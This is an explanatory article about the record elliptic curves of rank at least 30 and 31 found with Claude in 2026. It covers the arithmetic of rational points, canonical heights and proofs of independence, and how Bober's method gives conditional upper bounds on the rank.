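# The elliptic curves of rank at least 30 and at least 31 found with Claude in August 2026

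## What was found, and what the rank of an elliptic curve is

In August 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell, working with an internal version of Anthropic's AI model Claude, published two elliptic curves of higher rank than any published before. An elliptic curve is a smooth curve defined by a cubic equation in two unknowns. Its rank is a whole number that measures how plentiful the curve's rational points are, meaning points whose coordinates are each a whole number or a fraction. One of the new curves has rank at least 30 and the other at least 31. The previous published record was 29, set in 2024, eighteen years after the record of 28.

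Number theorists look for such curves partly because they do not know whether the rank has a limit. Nobody knows a general method for constructing a curve of a chosen rank, so each record consists of one equation and a list of points that proves the rank is at least the claimed value.

### The two curves

Both curves appeared on the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard, a public website of the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics (ICARM). The institute opened at Carnegie Mellon University on 1 September 2025 as a three-year pilot. As well as tracking the highest rank, the leaderboard collects curves that are small for their rank, under several measures of size. Each entry includes the points that establish the curve's rank.

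Somebody using the name "ranksunbounded" submitted the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #273* at 08:10 UTC on 20 August 2026. Its equation is

y² + xy = x³ − 201769035260418549083594900060734240952308696994802735114305555x + 1151107939141058565733479426024323225135665982951300586808823640527729578307228357301072889377

The website dropped, without warning, one of the thirty points submitted with the curve, possibly because of a bug in the program that read the submission. The remaining 29 points are only enough to show a tie with the 2024 record. The entry now lists all thirty.

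Three days later, at 20:02 UTC on 23 August, Howell submitted the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #302*, this time by name and with 31 points:

y² + xy + y = x³ + x² − 1284727764113567728281797636015784768866707681415849262157224232063x + 560368321454261339256859338901915312332769858684945406858043869199456710681989058863306170127006181

Howell's comment on that entry names the finders as Claude, Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell. The entry for the rank-30 curve has no such comment, so its attribution rests on later statements. Eric Weisstein's MathWorld article *Elliptic Curve Rank* attributes the pseudonymous submission to Claude working with Alpöge and Howell. The research organisation Epoch AI had posed the search for a rank-30 curve as an open problem for AI systems, and its *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* now credits both curves to an internal Claude model with Alpöge and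 Howell. The University of Zagreb's *Rank ≥ 31*, a page that the number theorist Andrej Dujella maintains, lists only Alpöge and Howell.

Alpöge was already a specialist when the search began. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Levent Hasan Ali Alpöge* records a 2020 Princeton doctorate under the number theorist Manjul Bhargava, with the dissertation *Points on Curves*. Alpöge's curriculum vitae lists an earlier undergraduate thesis on the whole-number points of elliptic curves. Alpöge was a junior fellow at Harvard from 2021 to 2025 and now works at Anthropic. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with Claude, and shared millions of lines of code for it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

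Howell's background is in security. The GitHub profile avahowell lists an affiliation with Penumbra Labs and links to its private cryptocurrency network. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, names Howell as a member of the Anthropic team that worked out in October 2026 where the unexplained seed values behind a widely used set of cryptographic elliptic curves came from. Bischoff's September 2026 article, *Anthropic's AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*, credits both people with extensive background knowledge of elliptic curves and describes their prompt to Claude as relatively simple.

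### Adding points on a curve

Every elliptic curve with rational coefficients has an equation of the form

y² + a₁xy + a₃y = x³ + a₂x² + a₄x + a₆

with whole numbers for a₁ to a₆. Dujella, in *High-Rank Elliptic Curves with Given Torsion Group and Some Applications*, gives this as the Weierstrass form. Five numbers therefore specify a curve. For the rank-30 curve they are 1, 0, 0 and then two numbers of 63 and 94 digits. For the rank-31 curve they are 1, 1, 1 and two numbers of 67 and 99 digits. (Press accounts prefer the shorter form y² = x³ + Ax + B, which a change of variables always produces.)

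A much smaller curve is enough to show the arithmetic. Take

y² + y = x³ + x² − 2x

and call it the example curve. The left side factors as y(y + 1) and the right side as x(x + 2)(x − 1), so six rational points are visible at once: x can be 0, 1 or −2, and y can be 0 or −1. The point (−1, 1) is on the curve too, because both sides then equal 2.

Any two rational points on the curve lead to another. For example, the line through (0, 0) and (−1, 1) is y = −x. Substituting −x for y in the curve's equation gives x² − x = x³ + x² − 2x, which simplifies to x³ − x = 0. The solutions are −1, 0 and 1. The first two are the x-coordinates of the original points, and x = 1 gives a new point, (1, −1).

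One more step completes the addition. The example curve is symmetric: replacing y by −1 − y leaves y² + y unchanged, so every point has a mirror image with the same x. The mirror image of (1, −1) is (1, 0), and mathematicians define the sum as that point:

(0, 0) + (−1, 1) = (1, 0)

The new point must be rational because a line of slope s meets the example curve in three points whose x-coordinates add up to s² − 1. If two of the points are rational, then so is the slope, and therefore so is the third x-coordinate. The same argument works for the record curves, where the sum is s² + a₁s − a₂.

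Adding a point to itself uses the tangent line at that point. At (0, 0) the tangent is y = −2x, and the x-coordinates of its three intersections with the curve add up to 3. The point (0, 0) counts as two of these intersections, both with x = 0, so the third is (3, −6). Its mirror image, (3, 5), is twice (0, 0). Adding (0, 0) again gives (−11/9, 28/27).

A vertical line is the exception, since it meets the curve in only two points, a point and its mirror image. Mathematicians therefore add a third, the "point at infinity" O, which lies on every vertical line. O acts as zero, so adding it to a point changes nothing. A point plus its mirror image gives O, so the mirror image is the point's negative. With these conventions, addition obeys the ordinary rules, including (P + Q) + R = P + (Q + R), which is much harder to prove than the others.

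### Torsion, independence and rank

A rational point is called a torsion point if adding it to itself repeatedly eventually gives zero, written O. On the curve y² = x³ + 1, for example, twice (2, 3) is (0, 1), three times (2, 3) is (−1, 0), and six times (2, 3) is O, after which the cycle repeats. Epoch AI used this curve in its problem statement to show how to format an answer, with 2, 0 and −1 as the x-coordinates. All three belong to torsion points, and the curve has rank 0, so the sample gives no hint about how to solve the problem.

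An elliptic curve over the rationals has at most 16 torsion points. This follows from a theorem of Barry Mazur, which Dujella quotes in the University of Zagreb's *History of elliptic curves rank records*, that the torsion points form one of only 15 possible groups. Any curve with more than 16 rational points must therefore have some of infinite order, meaning that their multiples never return to zero. The point (0, 0) on the example curve has infinite order.

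The theorem that makes rank a meaningful number is due to Louis Mordell, who proved it for rational coefficients in 1922. André Weil generalised it widely in 1929, as Daniels and Goodwillie recount in *On the ranks of elliptic curves with isogenies* (2016). The Mordell–Weil theorem guarantees that some finite list of rational points produces all the others by addition. In symbols, with E(ℚ) for the group of rational points on the curve E,

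E(ℚ) ≅ E(ℚ)ₜₒᵣₛ ⊕ ℤʳ

This means that there are r points P₁, …, Pᵣ such that every rational point can be written in exactly one way as a torsion point plus n₁P₁ + … + nᵣPᵣ, where n₁, …, nᵣ are integers. The number r is the rank. The theorem shows that r is finite, but its proof doesn't give a method that is guaranteed to compute r or find the points. Such a method, if it were fast enough for large coefficients, would make the search for record curves much more routine.

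The example curve has rank 2 and no torsion apart from O itself. Every rational point on it is m(0, 0) + n(−1, 1) for exactly one pair of whole numbers m and n, so its points form a grid. Here is a corner of the grid:

| | n = −1 | n = 0 | n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **m = 0** | (−1, −2) | O | (−1, 1) |
| **m = 1** | (4, −9) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| **m = 2** | (1/16, −55/64) | (3, 5) | (−2, −1) |

Most points in the grid are combinations of (0, 0) and (−1, 1) rather than multiples of either one. The point (1, 0), for example, can only be reached by using both. Popular accounts, including Quanta Magazine's *New Elliptic Curve Breaks 18-Year-Old Record*, describe a rank-2 curve as having two separate families of points, which is a fair first picture but leaves out these combinations. On a curve of rank 31, the grid has 31 directions.

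Points are independent if the only way to add integer multiples of them and get O is to take zero times each point. The points (0, 0) and (−1, 1) are independent, but (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (1, 0) are not, because (0, 0) + (−1, 1) − (1, 0) = O. The rank of a curve is the largest number of independent points it has.

A long list of points does not by itself prove that a curve has high rank. Anyone can extend the grid above to thirty points, or three thousand, and the rank of the example curve will still be 2. Proving a record takes a separate calculation to show that the points are independent, meaning that no relation of this kind holds among them, however large the multiples. Even independent points give only a lower bound. Thirty-one of them prove that the rank is at least 31, but they cannot rule out a 32nd independent point that nobody has found, which is why every record says "at least".

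The points on the two record curves look like those on the example curve, but their coordinates are longer. Of the 30 points listed for the first curve, 19 have whole-number coordinates, as do 18 of the 31 for the second. The first point on the rank-30 list has an x-coordinate of 31 digits and a y-coordinate of 47. When the coordinates are fractions, the denominator of x is the square of a whole number and the denominator of y is the cube of the same number. For example, the point (−11/9, 28/27) has denominators 3² and 3³, and one of the points on the rank-30 curve has denominators 529 = 23² and 12167 = 23³.

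### Counting points modulo a prime

A curve with infinitely many rational points is hard to survey directly, but number theorists learn a good deal about it by doing the arithmetic modulo a prime p, which means keeping only remainders after division by p. There are then only finitely many points to count. Modulo 3, for instance, x and y can each be only 0, 1 or 2, and five of the nine possible pairs satisfy the equation of the example curve: (0, 0), (0, 2), (1, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1). The point at infinity brings the total to six.

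The same count gives these totals for the first four primes:

| Prime p | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on the example curve modulo p | 5 | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| p + 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The bottom row shows the number of points expected on average. For each of the p values of x, the equation has two, one or no solutions for y, which averages out to roughly one. The point at infinity adds one more. Kim and Murty (2021), in *From the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer Conjecture to Nagao's Conjecture*, use the standard notation, in which Nₚ is the number of points modulo p and Nₚ = p + 1 − aₚ, so aₚ is the expected number minus the actual number. For the example curve, a₂, a₃, a₅ and a₇ are −2, −2, −3 and −5.

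All four are negative, which means there is a surplus of points each time. A theorem of Helmut Hasse says that the number of points differs from p + 1 by at most 2√p, so an elliptic curve can have at most 13 points modulo 7. Curves with many independent rational points tend to have such a surplus, and people who search for record curves use it to decide which candidates to examine more closely.

Rational points on the curve become points on the finite version. Modulo 7, the point (−11/9, 28/27) becomes (3/2, 0). Dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 4 modulo 7, since 2 × 4 = 8 leaves remainder 1, so this is (5, 0), one of the 13 points. Modulo 3, both denominators become 0, and the same point goes to the point at infinity. Reducing two points and then adding them gives the same result as adding them first and then reducing the sum.

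This gives a quick way to find the torsion of the example curve. For an odd prime p at which the curve stays smooth, distinct torsion points remain distinct after reduction, and the number of torsion points divides the number of points modulo p. Here it must divide both 6 and 13, so it is 1, and O is the only torsion point. The Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard lists the torsion of the rank-31 curve as trivial too.

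Modulo a few primes, the curve does not stay smooth. These are called primes of bad reduction. They are the prime factors of the discriminant, a whole number computed from the equation's five coefficients, provided those coefficients are no larger than necessary. The example curve has discriminant 389, which is prime, so 389 is its only bad prime. The rank-31 curve has twenty bad primes, ranging from 2 to an 80-digit number.

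Cryptographers mostly use elliptic curves over finite number systems. The standard curves whose seeds Howell's team traced are defined modulo a single very large prime or over a similar finite system. Each has finitely many points, all of them torsion points, so rank is not relevant.

### The line of records

Dujella's University of Zagreb history of rank records begins with a curve of rank at least 3, which Billing found in 1938. Jean-François Mestre raised the record to 14 in 1986. In 1992, Mestre raised it to 15, Koh-ichi Nagao to 17 and Stéfane Fermigier to 19. The table continues from there. Its last two rows use the leaderboard's dates and the later attributions.

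| Rank at least | Year | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1992 | Fermigier |
| 20 | 1993 | Nagao |
| 21 | 1994 | Nagao and Kouya |
| 22 | 1997 | Fermigier |
| 23 | 1998 | Martin and McMillen |
| 24 | 2000 | Martin and McMillen |
| 28 | 2006 | Elkies |
| 29 | 2024 | Elkies and Klagsbrun |
| 30 | 2026 (20 August) | Claude, Alpöge and Howell |
| 31 | 2026 (23 August) | Claude, Alpöge and Howell |

The table has no rows for ranks 25, 26 and 27 because Noam Elkies, a number theorist at Harvard, raised the record from 24 to 28 in 2006. According to Quanta Magazine, specialists then expected a burst of further records. None came until 2024, when Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun, of the Center for Communications Research in La Jolla, reached 29. The Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024) also dates rank 28 to 2006 and rank 29 to 2024.

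A table like this shows when a rank was announced, which is sometimes later than when the curve was found. Dujella notes that Rignaux had found the curve y² = x⁴ − 4432x² + 4190281 by 1921. It is equivalent to an elliptic curve of rank 6, but that rank enters the table's history only in 1974. MathWorld records that Elkies and Klagsbrun had found a curve of rank at least 30 in September 2025. They announced it only on 29 August 2026, nine days after "ranksunbounded" had posted a different one. The rank-31 curve had lost the record by 17 October, when theHigherGeometer (2026) reported that Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had a curve of rank at least 32.

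## Checking that 30 or 31 points are independent

Anyone can check a rank record without knowing where the curve came from, because the proof is arithmetic on the coefficients and the points. *Conditionally bounding analytic ranks of elliptic curves* (Bober, 2013) describes finding enough independent points as the basic way to prove a lower bound on the rank. This method relies on no unproved conjecture, which is why MathWorld calls the bound of 31 unconditional.

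A lower bound on a curve's rank can be checked from the curve's coefficients and a list of independent points. Lozano-Robledo (2020), in *Elliptic Curves of High Rank*, asked each team in a student contest for both, with a bound that the mathematics programs Magma or Sage could verify. Teams also had to be able to explain how they had found the curve, to establish originality, but the proof of the rank doesn't use that explanation.

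### Confirming that the points lie on a smooth curve

The check starts with the discriminant, which is zero exactly when the curve has a singular point, such as a crossing or a sharp tip. The rank-30 curve's discriminant is a negative number of 188 digits, so the curve is smooth.

An elliptic curve must not cross itself. Without this requirement, it would be easy to find any number of independent points. For example, the curve y² = x³ + x² crosses itself at (0, 0). Its other rational points can still be added by drawing lines, and matching each point (x, y) with the fraction (y + x)/(y − x) turns this addition into multiplication. The point (8, 24) matches 2, the point (3, 6) matches 3, and their sum, (24/25, 168/125), matches 6. No product of nonzero powers of different primes equals 1, so the points that match the first thirty primes are independent, as are those that match the first thousand.

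Next, the checker substitutes each point into the equation. The first point listed for the rank-30 curve has

x = −4761204159891138283979053265906
y = 44764265461782973805868732003346421827415264953

and both sides of the equation come to the same 94-digit number, which begins 2003839. The arithmetic has to be exact. Changing the last digit of y by one leaves roughly the first 47 digits of the left side as they were, and ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits, would not notice the difference.

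When the coordinates are fractions, multiplying both sides by a common denominator leaves an equation in whole numbers. For (−11/9, 28/27) on the example curve, multiplying by 3⁶ gives 784 + 756 = 1540 on the left and −1331 + 1089 + 1782 = 1540 on the right.

That leaves independence. Checkers have two quite different ways to prove it, one with real numbers and one with remainders.

### Canonical height

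The real-number proof starts from the fact that the multiples of a point get longer at a predictable rate. On the example curve, a point with x-coordinate x has a double whose x-coordinate is

(x⁴ + 4x² − 2x + 3) / (4x³ + 4x² − 8x + 1)

Because of the fourth power, doubling a point makes the numbers in its x-coordinate about four times as long. To measure the length, write x as a fraction in lowest terms and take the natural logarithm of the numerator or the denominator, whichever is larger in absolute value. Dividing by the square of the multiple cancels the expected growth. For (0, 0) the results are:

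| Multiple of (0, 0) | x-coordinate | Logarithm | Logarithm ÷ square of multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.0986 | 0.2747 |
| 4 | 114/121 | 4.7958 | 0.2997 |
| 8 | 1169154495/76860289 | 20.8795 | 0.3262 |

The last column converges to 0.3270. This limit is the canonical height of the point. In symbols, with h(P) for the logarithm,

ĥ(P) = lim h(2ᵏP) / 4ᵏ as k → ∞

Some textbooks use half this value, which makes no difference to the proof. The multiples of a torsion point repeat, so the logarithms for these multiples stay bounded and the canonical height is zero. Conversely, if the canonical height of P is zero, the x-coordinates of all its multiples have bounded length. Only finitely many rational points have x-coordinates within that bound, so the multiples must repeat and P is a torsion point.

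Multiplying a point by n multiplies its canonical height by exactly n². The heights of sums and differences are also linked:

ĥ(P + Q) + ĥ(P − Q) = 2ĥ(P) + 2ĥ(Q)

The points (0, 0) and (−1, 1) have heights 0.3270 and 0.6867. Their sum is (1, 0), with height 0.4767, and their difference is (4, −9), with height 1.5506. Both sides of the formula come to 2.0273.

### The table of height pairings

The height pairing of two points is

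⟨P, Q⟩ = ½[ĥ(P + Q) − ĥ(P) − ĥ(Q)]

Pairing a point with itself gives its height. The formula for sums and differences implies that the pairing is additive, so ⟨P + Q, R⟩ = ⟨P, R⟩ + ⟨Q, R⟩. It behaves like the dot product of two vectors. Here is the table of pairings for the example curve:

| | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **(0, 0)** | 0.3270 | −0.2685 |
| **(−1, 1)** | −0.2685 | 0.6867 |

Its determinant is 0.3270 × 0.6867 − 0.2685², or about 0.1525. This is the regulator of the two points, and because it is not zero, the points are independent.

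To see why, suppose that some points P₁, …, Pᵣ satisfy a relation n₁P₁ + … + nᵣPᵣ = O. Pairing both sides with any point Pⱼ gives

n₁⟨P₁, Pⱼ⟩ + … + nᵣ⟨Pᵣ, Pⱼ⟩ = 0

This holds for every j, so multiplying the rows of the table by n₁, …, nᵣ respectively and adding them gives a row of zeros. If the multipliers are not all zero, the table's determinant must be zero. A nonzero determinant therefore rules out every such relation, including those with coefficients too large for any search to reach.

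Adding the dependent point (1, 0) to the table makes the determinant zero, because the new row, 0.0585, 0.4182, 0.4767, is the sum of the rows for (0, 0) and (−1, 1).

For the rank-30 curve, the table has 30 rows and 30 columns. The Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard gives the regulator as about 1.07 × 10³⁷ for that curve and about 5.52 × 10³⁹ for the 31 points of the later curve. A nonzero regulator shows that the points are independent. Its size is not evidence of anything, since it depends on which points the finders chose to list. Replacing one point by its double, for example, would multiply the regulator by four.

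### How precise the heights must be

A computer calculates heights only approximately, so a rounding error can make a zero determinant look like a small nonzero one. If the last entry for (1, 0) had come out as 0.4768 instead of 0.4767, the determinant of the three dependent points would have been about 0.000015. The calculation therefore needs a bound on its error.

For the example curve, one decimal place is enough to show that the determinant is positive. The heights round to 0.3 and 0.7, and the pairing rounds to −0.3. The true heights are therefore at least 0.25 and 0.65, and the pairing is at most 0.35 in absolute value, so the determinant is at least 0.25 × 0.65 − 0.35² = 0.04.

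A 30-by-30 table needs more digits, because its determinant is a sum of 30! products that mostly cancel. We can estimate how many from the table's eigenvalues, which are thirty positive numbers whose product is the determinant and whose sum is the sum of the heights. If the heights average no more than 100, which is easy to confirm once a computer has found them, the eigenvalues add up to at most 3,000. Their product can then reach 10³⁷ only if each is larger than 10⁻²². Errors of 10⁻²⁵ in the entries would shift an eigenvalue by at most 3 × 10⁻²⁴, far too little to make it zero, so 25 decimal places are enough under that assumption. The leaderboard prints both regulators to about 100 significant digits.

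Software computes a height to 25 decimal places by splitting it into a contribution from the real numbers and contributions from individual primes, all of which it can compute quickly. Doubling points as in the definition could not reach this precision in practice, because each doubling cuts the error by a factor of about four but also makes the numbers four times as long. The numbers would end up with more than 10²⁴ digits.

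Conrad (2011) reports in *Maximal Known Rank over Q* that the independence proof for the 28 points on Elkies's 2006 curve also approximated a real determinant accurately enough to show that it was nonzero. A stricter approach is to carry an error bound through every step. *Antichain polynomials of products of chains and minuscule posets* (2026) does this for a different calculation on an elliptic curve. Its software stores each number as a small interval or disc that is certain to contain the true value, and uses an ordinary floating-point result only as a cross-check.

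### An exact proof with remainders

The other proof needs no real numbers at all. Suppose that

m(0, 0) + n(−1, 1) = O

for some whole numbers m and n. The relation must still hold after reducing both points modulo any prime at which the example curve stays smooth.

The first reduction is modulo 3. Twice (0, 0) is (3, 5), which reduces to (0, 2), the mirror image of (0, 0). So (0, 0) has order 3 modulo 3, meaning that three times the point is O. The point (−1, 1) reduces to (2, 1), which is its own mirror image, so it has order 2. Multiplying the relation by 3 removes the (0, 0) term and leaves 3n(−1, 1) = O, so 3n is even, and therefore n is even.

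The prime 11 deals with m. There the curve has 16 points, and a short calculation finds the double of each:

| Points modulo 11 | Double |
|---|---|
| O, (2, 5), (3, 5), (5, 5) | O |
| (0, 0), (0, 10), (6, 4), (6, 6) | (3, 5) |
| The eight points with x = 1, 4, 9 or 10 | (6, 4) or (6, 6) |

The point (0, 0) does not appear in the right-hand column, so it isn't the double of any point. Since n is even, n(−1, 1) is a double, and by the relation m(0, 0) is a double too. If m were odd, (m − 1)(0, 0) would also be a double, and so would the difference m(0, 0) − (m − 1)(0, 0), which is (0, 0). Therefore m is even.

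Now write m = 2m′ and n = 2n′. Twice the point m′(0, 0) + n′(−1, 1) is O, and the example curve has no torsion apart from O, so that point must be O. The same argument then shows that m′ and n′ are even, and it can be repeated indefinitely. Zero is the only integer that can be halved indefinitely and remain an integer, so m = n = 0 and the points are independent.

The halving step requires only that the curve have no rational point of order 2. An odd number of points modulo one prime can establish this, because a group with an odd number of elements has no element of order 2. The example curve, for instance, has 13 points modulo 7. *Elliptic curves with torsion Z/5Z* (2026) uses the same argument for two families of curves, with counts of 75 points modulo 71 and 15 points modulo 11. According to the leaderboard, the rank-31 curve has trivial torsion, so the halving step works there too.

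With 31 points it is easier to organise the argument as a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each point. A column comes from a prime p and a rule that gives each point modulo p the value 0 or 1, in such a way that values add modulo 2 when points do. Every double then gets 0. For the example curve, the primes 3 and 11 can supply these columns:

| | Modulo 3 | Modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|
| **(0, 0)** | 0 | 1 |
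| **(−1, 1)** | 1 | 0 |

If no nonempty set of rows adds to zero modulo 2, every coefficient in a relation among the points must be even, and the halving argument completes the proof. Each prime gives at most two useful columns, so 31 points require at least sixteen primes.

In *Seeking help verifying possible unlisted j-invariant with rank 3*, Rice (2025) asked about a curve of rank 3 and had collected twelve points on it. The number theorist John Cremona compared the two proofs in his answer. His program for the exact test, indep_test, avoids precision problems, but when points are dependent it does not produce the relation between them. Heights can suggest a relation, which exact arithmetic can then confirm.

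The exact test can also be inconclusive when the points are independent. On the example curve, (0, 0) and (10/9, −35/27) are independent, but the second point is twice (−1, 1), so its row contains only zeros for every prime. The remedy is to replace that point with (−1, 1) and run the test again.

### What a submission contains, and the point that went missing

For its open problem, Epoch AI asked for a file with just two entries: the curve's five coefficients as whole numbers, and exactly 30 x-coordinates as whole numbers or fractions. Its verifier does not accept decimal approximations. Someone with 31 independent points would leave one out, since any 30 of them are also independent.

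The y-coordinates are unnecessary because the verifier can recover them. Once x is fixed, the curve's equation is quadratic in y, and its solutions are rational exactly when

(a₁x + a₃)² + 4(x³ + a₂x² + a₄x + a₆)

is the square of a rational number. On the example curve, x = 3 gives 121 = 11², so y is 5 or −6. By contrast, x = 2 gives 33, which is not a square, and a file with that coordinate would fail. The choice between the two values of y doesn't matter either. They belong to a point and its negative, and swapping one for the other only changes the sign of a coefficient in any relation.

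Neither Epoch AI's instructions nor the leaderboard's entries explain how the software proves that the points are independent, but the printed regulators show that the leaderboard computes height pairings. Each entry links to the website's source code and to a machine-readable copy of the data, so readers can repeat the check with other software.

The point missing from the rank-30 submission was lost before any of this mathematics was applied. Andrew Sutherland's note on the leaderboard entry links to the fix for the suspected bug, and the entry was last updated a little over three hours after the submission.

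Losing a point in this way weakens the bound but cannot create a false record. An error that overstated the bound, such as accepting a dependent point because of rounding, would have been much more serious. The simplest protection against a lost point is to compare the number of points sent with the number stored, or to compare two copies of the list. For the rank-31 curve, the University of Zagreb page gives the same 31 points as the leaderboard.

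## Whether the ranks are exactly 30 and 31

The points listed for the two record curves found with Claude give only lower bounds on their ranks. Proving an exact rank also requires showing that no further independent points exist, however many digits their coordinates have. All published arguments that do this for these curves assume two famous conjectures.

### Why no method is guaranteed to finish

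The classical way to bound a rank from above is descent, which sorts the rational points into classes. Two points are in the same class when their difference is twice a rational point. A curve of rank r with no rational point of order 2 has exactly 2ʳ classes. The example curve has four, represented by O, (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (1, 0).

Descent gives each class a label and lists all the labels that pass certain tests over the real numbers and modulo powers of primes. The labels that pass form the 2-Selmer group. Klagsbrun, Sherman and Weigandt point out in *The Elkies Curve Has Rank 28 Subject only to GRH* (2016) that a computer can always work out this group in principle. If a curve has no points of order 2 and 2ˢ labels pass, its rank is at most s.

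A label can pass every test without belonging to any rational point. The Tate–Shafarevich group measures how often this happens. Finer tests, based on multiples of 4, 8 and so on, remove some of the false labels, and Bober notes that the upper and lower bounds should eventually meet if the Tate–Shafarevich group is finite. Nobody has proved that it always is, so a computer could run descent alongside a search for points with no guarantee that the two bounds would ever meet.

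Even the simplest descent is very slow when a curve has large coefficients. Bober remarks that it is easy to write down a curve on which mwrank, John Cremona's descent program, would effectively run forever.

### The L-function of a curve

Another way to bound the rank uses the numbers of points modulo primes. With aₚ = p + 1 − Nₚ as before, the L-function of an elliptic curve E is the product over all primes

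L(s, E) = ∏ 1 / (1 − aₚp⁻ˢ + p¹⁻²ˢ)

with a shorter factor at the bad primes. If we put s = 1, the factor for a good prime p becomes p/Nₚ. A surplus of points makes this fraction small. For the example curve the first four factors are 2/5, 3/6, 5/9 and 7/13, and their product is already down to about 0.06.

This is only a heuristic, since the product converges only when the real part of s is greater than 3/2. The modularity theorem, however, extends L(s, E) to every complex number s, including s = 1. The order to which the function vanishes at s = 1 is called the analytic rank. If the analytic rank is 2, for example, the function and its first derivative are zero there but the second derivative isn't. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture (BSD) is that the analytic rank equals the rank.

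Two more numbers describe the L-function. The first is the conductor N, a product of the bad primes, some raised to higher powers. For the example curve, N is 389. For curve 273, the rank-30 curve, N is the product of the fourteen bad primes, about 2.4 × 10¹⁴⁷. For curve 302, the rank-31 curve, the product includes 5², and N is about 9.1 × 10¹⁶².

The root number is either +1 or −1. It is the sign in an equation that relates the L-function at s to its value at 2 − s: if

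Λ(s) = Nˢᐟ² (2π)⁻ˢ Γ(s) L(s, E)

then Λ(s) equals the root number times Λ(2 − s). A root number of +1 makes Λ symmetric about s = 1, so the order of vanishing is even. A root number of −1 makes it odd. This means that an upper bound on the order can be off by one and still give the right answer.

Calculating the L-function directly is infeasible for record curves. The usual methods add up about √N terms, which is about 5 × 10⁷³ for curve 273. Bober estimates that just adding 1 to itself 10⁷⁰ times would take 10⁵³ years of computer time. Numerical calculation also can't show that a derivative is exactly zero, only that it is very close to zero. Mathematicians have ways to prove the exact order of vanishing when it is at most 3, but not when it is 30.

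### Bober's method

Bober's method, which builds on earlier work by Mestre, avoids evaluating the function at all. It adds up a quantity over the zeros of L(s, E). Write each nontrivial zero as 1 + iγ, so that a zero at s = 1 has γ = 0. The generalized Riemann hypothesis (GRH) for L(s, E) says that every γ is a real number. (Bober shifts the variable so that the central point is 1/2 instead of 1, which makes no difference to the argument.)

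Now choose a positive number Δ and let

f(γ) = (sin(πΔγ) / (πΔγ))²

with f(0) = 1. For real γ this is a square, so it is never negative. Each zero at s = 1 adds exactly 1 to the sum of f(γ) over all zeros, counted with multiplicity, and under GRH no other zero can subtract anything. The sum is therefore at least as large as the order of vanishing. Without GRH, γ could be complex and f(γ) could contribute a negative amount, so the sum might fall below the true order.

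What makes this useful is that nobody has to find the zeros. An identity called the explicit formula gives the same sum from the conductor and the point counts:

Σ f(γ) = log(√N/2π)/(πΔ) + G(Δ) − (1/πΔ) Σ (b(q) log p / q)(1 − log q/(2πΔ))

The sum on the right runs over prime powers q = pᵏ smaller than exp(2πΔ). The term G(Δ) does not depend on the curve and is usually small. At good primes, b(p) = aₚ, b(p²) = aₚ² − 2p and b(p³) = aₚ³ − 3paₚ. A surplus of points modulo p raises the total because of the minus sign.

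The sum stops at exp(2πΔ) because the Fourier transform of the chosen f is zero beyond Δ. Any other test function with f(0) = 1 and no negative values would also give a valid upper bound, but the sum might then include infinitely many primes.

For the example curve, the calculation can be done by hand. If Δ is about 0.38, then exp(2πΔ) = 11, and the four point counts given earlier are enough:

| Prime power q | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
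|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b(q) | −2 | −2 | 0 | −3 | −5 | 4 | −2 |
| Contribution | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.02 |

The prime powers contribute 1.20, the conductor 0.95 and G(Δ) 0.06, for a total of about 2.2. The order of vanishing is a whole number, so under GRH it is at most 2. With Δ = 2, which uses primes up to about 287,000, Bober gets 2.0095. To check the program, Bober computed 159,650 zeros of this L-function and added up f(γ) directly. The two results differ by less than 0.00001.

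A larger Δ makes f narrower, so the zeros away from s = 1 count for less and the cap moves closer to the true order. The computation also takes much longer, because the range of primes grows exponentially with Δ. Klagsbrun and colleagues needed about three minutes with Δ = 3.1 for a curve of rank 27 that Elkies had not published, and about 40 hours with Δ = 4 for Elkies's 2006 curve. Bober puts the practical limit on Δ a little above 4.

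These are the results for earlier record curves and the rank-27 curve:

| Known points | Δ | Sum over zeros | Root number | Rank under BSD and GRH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 21.70 | +1 | 20 |
| 21 | 2.5 | 22.68 | −1 | 21 |
| 22 | 2.0 | 23.71 | +1 | 22 |
| 23 | 2.5 | 24.49 | −1 | 23 |
| 24 | 2.5 | 25.57 | +1 | 24 |
| 27 | 3.1 | below 29 | −1 | 27 |
| 28 | 3.2 | 31.30 | +1 | 28 or 30 |
| 28 | 4.0 | below 30 | +1 | 28 |

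The result in every row depends on the root number. Without it, the first curve could have an analytic rank of 21. Bober also ran the method with Δ = 2 on all 790,677 isogeny classes of conductor below 180,000 (groups of closely related curves with the same L-function). Rounding the sum down gave the correct rank in all but 9,882 cases, where the result was one too high, an error the root number corrects.

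### Applying it to curves 273 and 302

Andrew Sutherland applied the method to curve 273 within hours of its submission. According to Sutherland's note on the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard, taking Δ = 4.25 gives an upper bound of 31 on the order of vanishing. The root number is +1, so the order is even and is at most 30. If BSD holds, the rank equals this order, and since the thirty points show that the rank is at least 30, it is exactly 30.

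With Δ = 4.25, the calculation covers primes up to about 4 × 10¹¹. The conductor contributes 12.6 to the sum, so the point counts must contribute about 19. On a typical curve of this conductor, surpluses and deficits of points roughly cancel, so the total would be nearer to 12.6. Bober treats this kind of excess as mild evidence for BSD, because the zeros of the L-function seem to cluster near s = 1 on curves with many known points.

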